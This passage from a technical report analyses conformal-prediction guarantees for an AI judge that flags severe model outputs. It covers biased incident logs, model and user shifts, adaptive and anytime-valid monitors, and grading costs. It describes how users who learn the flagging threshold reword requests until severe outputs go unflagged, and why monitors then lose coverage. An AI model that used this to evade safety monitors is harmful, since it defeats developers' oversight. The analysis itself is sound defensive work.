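The log alone does not provide an estimate of G. The same recorded scores could come from a log with G = 1, where every severe output was equally likely to be recorded, or from one with G = 100, where the log omits most of the judge's mistakes.

One way to choose G is to consider the stages separately. If one severe output could be twice as likely as another to get through each of the six stages, G would be 64. The true miss rate could then reach 88% at the usual calibration level, and a finite 90% threshold would require 576 severe outputs. For an internal log, where perhaps only detection and recording matter, G would be 4. The factor of 2 is a guess, but it suggests that a G as low as 5 is hard to defend for a public database.

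Two independent logs would give better evidence. Suppose one contains 20 of the severe outputs that the intervals missed, the other contains 10, and five appear in both. The second log then contains a quarter of the first log's cases. If the logs are independent, it also contains about a quarter of all such cases, so the total is about 40. Repeating this estimate for severe outputs that the intervals covered would show whether either log records them at a higher rate than missed ones.

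But AI incident databases are not independent, since they largely draw on the same news coverage. This inflates their overlap and makes the estimated total too small. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, gives no such estimate because the compilations that could have served as a second list had already supplied some of its records.

The developer can also compare the log with a random sample of graded outputs. Sahoo and colleagues had a similar comparison for mental health, between an online survey that few people answered and a telephone survey with a higher response rate. If the intervals miss 10% of logged severe outputs and 20% of those in a random sample, the odds of a miss are 1/9 and 1/4, so covered severe outputs were 2.25 times as likely to enter the log as missed ones. This ratio is an average for one threshold, so G may be larger.

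A random sample with enough severe outputs for this comparison would also measure the miss rate without the log, so the comparison is worthwhile mainly if its result applies to later logs. That requires reporting habits to stay the same. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites evidence that reporting habits do change in US commercial aviation, where voluntary reports tend to increase after accidents.

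### Severe outputs that can never be recorded

Some severe outputs may have no chance of entering the log. The ratio between recording probabilities is then infinite, and no finite G exists.

As with prompts that red-teamers never try, the intervals could miss all of these outputs. If they make up a share h of the severe stratum, a miss rate of α among the others allows an overall miss rate of

h + (1 − h)α.

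With h = 50% and α = 10%, the miss rate could be as high as 55%. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* reaches the same figure for predictions over time when half the outcomes stay hidden and every hidden one is a miss. A stricter threshold cannot fix this, because even perfect coverage of the recordable outputs could leave a miss rate of h. To promise 90% coverage, the developer would have to know that h is below 10%, and the log contains no information about h.

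Incident logs can miss harmful outputs. A user who follows bad medical advice may never connect the illness with the chatbot, and a criminal who gets useful instructions has good reason not to report them. A random sample of the developer's own traffic can include both kinds of conversation, although graders might not recognise the harm. If people run a downloaded copy of the model on their own computers, the developer has no traffic from those copies to sample.

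## Changes in models, users and attackers after calibration

Even a random sample of the developer's own traffic represents only the period it comes from. Later, the developer may release a new model version, people may find new uses for the model, and people who want harmful outputs may learn to get past the safeguard. The developer knows when a new version will be released, and can often see new uses in the prompts before anyone has graded an output. But people who adapt to the safeguard may leave no trace except severe outputs that nobody flags.

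### What a new version changes

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* tested four models and then their successors on the same 726 adversarial prompts. People gave the answers 82,256 ratings, from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). An attack counts as successful if the answer is harmful at all, even mildly.

| Models | Attack success | Ratings of 4 or 5 | Share of those that are 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
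| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9.4% → 5.5% | 55% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 3.2% → 4.4% | 55% → 34% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 37.6% → 29.2% | 60% → 47% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 20.5% → 18.2% | 62% → 48% |

GPT-5 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o, but fewer of them were severe. Separate thresholds allow for changes in how common each stratum is, but the last column suggests that the mix of grades within the severe range changed too. However, a panel of 17 people rated the older models and a panel of 12 rated the newer ones, and the share of 5s fell in all four families, so part of the change may come from raters using the top grade more sparingly. A developer can check this by having the new panel regrade some old outputs.

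Harmless answers also changed. Stock refusals account for 63% of GPT-4o's ratings but 0.4% of GPT-5's. A judge rarely misgrades a stock refusal, so a threshold for minor outputs would probably be too low for GPT-5 if it were calibrated on GPT-4o.

### New uses and people who adapt

Suppose a new product lets the model act as an agent, and agent actions then make up most of the severe outputs. Likelihood-ratio weights can correct for this change if the judge's errors on each kind of severe output stay the same. The size of such a change matters more than the time since calibration. In the Texas crash data, coverage held up in later years but fell in most new counties.

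Adaptation is harder to correct for because the severe outputs then depend on the flagging threshold. In the running example, the severe threshold is 4.5, so the developer flags outputs that the judge grades 2.5 or higher. Suppose some users can tell when the developer holds an output for review, and they reword their requests until the output is no longer held. The intervals usually cover 45 of 50 severe outputs. If these users add 10 unflagged severe outputs, which the intervals don't cover, coverage falls from 90% to 75% (45 of 60). If the developer then flags everything graded 1 or higher, the same users can look for severe outputs that the judge grades below 1.

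Social pressure can also reduce calibrated coverage. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) found that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models were shown a unanimous wrong answer from others.

### A bound on the coverage lost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss without assuming anything about the data. The developer gives each calibration output i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and the new output a weight of 1. Dividing by the total weight gives each output a share vᵢ, and the threshold is the weighted quantile of the scores. Then

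coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ vᵢdᵢ,

where the sum runs over the calibration outputs. Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the scores and the distribution after the new output trades places with output i.

The proof picks an output at random, with probability equal to its share, and swaps it with the new one. If no swap changed the distribution of the scores, the usual rank argument would give coverage of at least 1 − α. A swap with output i can change the probability of a miss by at most dᵢ, so coverage can fall below 1 − α by at most the average of the dᵢ, weighted by the outputs' shares.

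If the outputs are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of output i and the new output. If all the calibration outputs come from one distribution, the factor of two is unnecessary. The bound depends only on the scores, so a change of topic does not loosen it if the judge's errors keep the same distribution.

The same percentage-point loss in coverage matters more at strict targets. A loss of 5 points raises the miss rate from 10% to 15% at a 90% target, but from 1% to 6% at a 99% target.

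### Why a small overall change can replace every severe output

Suppose 0.5% of outputs are severe. After calibration, a new kind of severe output replaces all of these, and the judge always rates the new kind as harmless. If the other outputs stay the same, the distance between the old and new distributions is only 0.005. Marginal coverage can then fall by at most half a percentage point, but coverage of severe outputs can fall to zero.

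If the severe share stays at p, an overall distance of d allows a distance of up to d/p within the severe stratum, because differences within the stratum are multiplied by p in the overall distance. With p = 0.005, this bound limits the loss of severe coverage to 5 percentage points only if the overall distance is at most 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025. Ordinary variation in traffic is probably larger than that, so the developer needs to bound the distance among severe outputs directly. This requires either severe outputs from after the change or an assumption about them.

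### Giving recent outputs more weight

Giving older outputs less weight can reduce the loss of coverage. Barber and colleagues derive two limits on this loss for independent outputs, where the most recent calibration output has weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on. If the distribution drifts by at most ε per output, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). If it changed abruptly k calibration outputs ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most ρᵏ.

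In a simulation of 2,000 cases, the relationship between features and outcome drifted gradually, and the target coverage was 90%. Weighting recent cases more heavily, with each case given 0.99 times the weight of the next (ρ = 0.99), raised average coverage from 83.8% to 88.8% and average interval width from 3.73 to 4.29. On Australian electricity data, weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. Unlike likelihood-ratio weights, weights fixed in advance also preserve the full coverage guarantee if the data turn out to be exchangeable.

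In a rare stratum, quickly reducing the weight of old outputs leaves too little data. If each new severe output multiplies the weights of earlier ones by ρ = 0.9, the calibration scores always have less than 90% of the total weight, so a 90% threshold is infinite however many severe outputs the developer has. With ρ = 0.95 and enough calibration data, the threshold can be finite. But after an abrupt change, the developer needs 59 new severe outputs before the bound on the coverage loss falls below 5 percentage points. If one output in 200 is severe, the panel has to grade about 11,800 outputs to find them.

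### Adaptive conformal inference

Another approach adjusts the miscoverage level in response to misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the update

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if interval t missed the true value and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how fast the level moves. With a 90% target and γ = 0.005, the value they use, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which tends to widen later intervals, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

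After T updates, whatever the data, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

The proof first shows that the level can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the interval is the whole scale, which cannot miss, and above 1 the interval is empty, which always misses. Summing the updates then shows that the total excess of misses equals the change in the level divided by γ. For a starting level of 0.1, the miss rate is therefore within 181/T of its target, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 updates.

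Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-price volatility. Coverage over two-year windows varied no more than chance would explain, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when intervals with a fixed level failed.

The long-run coverage guarantee does not apply to the next output. A rule that repeatedly returned the whole scale nine times and then an empty interval once would have exactly 90% coverage in the long run on any data. A run of misses can also cause harm before later hits bring the average back to the target.

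Controlling average coverage too tightly can make individual intervals worse. Among 10,000 independent outputs, calibrated 90% intervals miss about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. To stay much closer to 1,000, a method would have to widen intervals after too many misses and narrow them after too few. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that this harm is unavoidable when the permitted deviation in the number of misses grows more slowly than the square root of the number of outputs. With looser limits, a method can come about as close to the target coverage on each output as split conformal prediction does on independent data, and still control average coverage on any data.

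*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) introduces a version of online conformal inference with bounds for shorter periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method designed to react faster, but its guarantee still applies only over the long run.

A method can meet the long-run target without tracking a change well. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, prove that the long-run limit holds however the method weights past cases. They also tried giving more weight to prompts similar to the current one, and tested this on quiz answers and toxic text from small language models. All the adaptive methods met the target, but weighting by similarity had no consistent advantage over adaptive methods that used a short window of recent cases.

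### One update per 200 outputs

A single update for all outputs, like a pooled threshold, doesn't guarantee coverage within the severe stratum. A separate update for that stratum avoids this problem, but it gets only one observation for every 200 outputs, even if the panel grades them all.

After 10,000 outputs there have been about 50 updates, and the limit of 181/50 is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 5 percentage points takes 3,620 severe outputs, or 724,000 gradings. If the intervals suddenly start to miss every severe output, the reaction is faster but still slow. With the same 50 calibration scores, it takes 18 misses, or about 3,600 gradings, to bring the level from 0.1 to below 1/51, where the threshold becomes infinite and the developer flags everything.

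A step size of 0.05 would cut the 724,000 gradings to 76,000, but two misses in a row would lower the level from 0.1 to 0.01, which is below 1/51. Even intervals with the intended coverage miss two severe outputs in a row fairly often, and each time people would have to read every output for a while.

If the panel grades only flagged outputs, the update can move in the wrong direction. Under the simpler score, a severe output is covered exactly when it is flagged, so every severe output the panel sees counts as covered. The level then keeps rising, the threshold falls, and the developer flags fewer outputs, even if the intervals are missing many severe ones.

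### Anytime-valid monitoring

Some operators need an error limit to hold at all times, not just on average over the long run. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose contract requires that errors never exceed 5% of a chatbot's released answers. The paper's method is anytime-valid, meaning the operator can check the evidence after every answer without raising the chance of a false conclusion.

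It works like a series of bets. To show that the intervals miss fewer than 10% of severe outputs, the developer starts with a stake of 1 and bets on a hit for each severe output that the panel grades. With the largest bet that Khosravi and Huo allow, a hit multiplies the stake by 1.056 and a miss halves it. If the true miss rate is 10% or more, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A stake of 20 is therefore evidence at 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%.

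With no misses, this takes 56 severe outputs, or 11,200 gradings, compared with 29 severe outputs for a test planned in advance and evaluated once. Each miss raises the number of hits required by about 13. The certificate covers the period when the developer collected the evidence, so a later change can make it out of date.

Khosravi and Huo run such a bet for each possible cut-off on the model's confidence and release answers using the most permissive cut-off that passes. If none passes, they release nothing. They prove that the time to certification grows with the inverse square of the gap between the error rate and the limit, so halving the gap quadruples the time. In their setting, an automatic check, such as a rule about drug doses, covers every answer, whereas severity grades require a panel.

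The developer can reverse the bet to get an alarm when the miss rate rises above 10%. The table gives rough waiting times if the developer happens to choose the ideal bet and accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Miss rate after the change | Severe outputs before the alarm | Outputs to grade |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67 | 13,500 |
| 30% | 20 | 3,900 |
| 50% | 6 | 1,200 |

### When a model moves to harder data

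Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested static, adaptive and anytime-valid methods on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. Each method used a confidence score to decide which answers to release, to keep the average error of released answers at or below 10%. In 16 transfers, Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another where the models' average error was 40 to 84%.

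The static method missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers, and so did the adaptive method at each of seven step sizes. The few runs that met the target withheld almost every answer. An anytime-valid monitor certified none of the 16 transfers, but it always stayed within the limit because it withheld the answers it could not certify. On easier data it released 65 to 97% of answers.

No method could have released most answers on the hardest data while keeping their average error at 10%. If a method releases a share r of answers with that average error, and every withheld answer is completely wrong, the overall error is 0.1r + (1 − r). The released share can therefore be at most two thirds when the overall error is 40%, and at most 18% when the overall error is 84%.

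The adaptive result is weaker evidence. After a bad answer, Kotte's published formula lowers the confidence required for release, which would release more answers when it should release fewer. If the code does the same, the experiment is not a fair test of adaptive conformal inference. In a milder test with gradual changes, though, the adaptive method cut the number of failing configurations from 15 of 25 to 1.

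Kotte also proves that if the data can change in any way, a method that learns about errors only in the answers it releases cannot release answers and still guarantee the error limit at all times. The monitor avoids this problem because it also receives the correct answers to questions it withheld. A developer whose panel reads only flagged outputs has the opposite gap, since the developer learns nothing about the rest.

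### Querying a small share of labels

The panel can fill that gap by grading a small random share of outputs. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) study a system that must choose whether to output a prediction set or request the true label for each input. It never receives feedback on whether the sets it output contained the true label.

Their method queries the label of each input at random with a fixed probability, which is T^(−1/3) for T inputs, or about 4.6% for 10,000 inputs. When it receives a label, it scores how every candidate threshold would have performed on that input and divides each score by the query probability. It then favours thresholds that have covered the label with small sets.

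Skalse and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. They trained a small classifier on ordinary prompts. Its accuracy was 0.785 on 8,584 other ordinary prompts and 0.591 on 6,404 adversarial ones. With 64 candidate thresholds and one setting of the method, the prediction sets for adversarial prompts included the true label 72% of the time and contained 3.0 of the 14 labels on average.

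The method queried about 5% of labels in a comparison with adaptive conformal inference, which used all of them and gave somewhat smaller sets at similar coverage. But with 32 thresholds and 6,404 prompts, the proven guarantee allows expected coverage to be up to 25 percentage points below the chosen setting.

The guarantee also assumes that the adversary fixes all the inputs in advance. It therefore covers cleverly worded prompts, but not people who change their prompts after seeing the system's responses. Like the other averages, it does not apply to each kind of risk separately. If 50 of 10,000 outputs are severe, a 4.6% query rate would find only two or three of them.

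### Choosing a response

A developer who suspects a change can recalibrate, widen the intervals, abstain or withdraw the guarantee.

| Response | Signal | Delay in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | A new version, or an alarm on the miss rate | About 1,800 gradings for a finite 90% threshold, 5,800 for 95% confidence |
| Widen | A limited change in the prompts | None, if the change is visible without grades |
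| Abstain | Outputs unlike those in the calibration set | None, if the outputs look unusual |
| Withdraw | An alarm, or a change that the developer cannot bound | 1,200 to 13,500 gradings if the developer waits for an alarm |

Recalibration suits a new model version because the developer can do it before release. The developer runs a random sample of recent prompts through the new version and has the panel grade the outputs. This takes as much grading as any other calibration, but no one uses the new version with the old threshold in the meantime. If the change comes from users, the old threshold stays in use while the panel looks for new severe outputs.

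Widening the intervals to allow for a change requires assuming a limit on its size. If the distance among severe outputs is at most 0.05, calibrating at 95% keeps coverage at 90% or more. With 50 severe outputs, calibrating at 95% means using the 49th smallest score, which in the earlier example required people to read about 6,200 of every 10,000 outputs. Widening with 50 scores can maintain 90% coverage only for distances up to about 0.08, because the miscoverage level cannot go below 1/51.

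Abstaining means blocking the outputs in question or sending all of them to human reviewers. It is practical for a new product that produces 5% of outputs, but not if most of the traffic has changed. It also does little against people who make dangerous requests look ordinary.

After withdrawing the guarantee of 90% coverage, the developer can still use the judge's grades to decide what people read first. If the developer waits for an alarm before withdrawing it, the intervals may already have missed many severe outputs. Suppose the model produces a million outputs a week, of which 5,000 are severe, and the panel grades 1,000 of the million at random. If the miss rate doubles to 20%, the alarm takes about 13 weeks, and by then the intervals have missed over 6,000 more severe outputs than the guarantee allowed.

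It is safer to let the guarantee expire on a fixed date and at every release, and to renew it only after the panel has graded enough new severe outputs. But if people adapt to the threshold itself, the new outputs show only how people behaved before the developer changed it.
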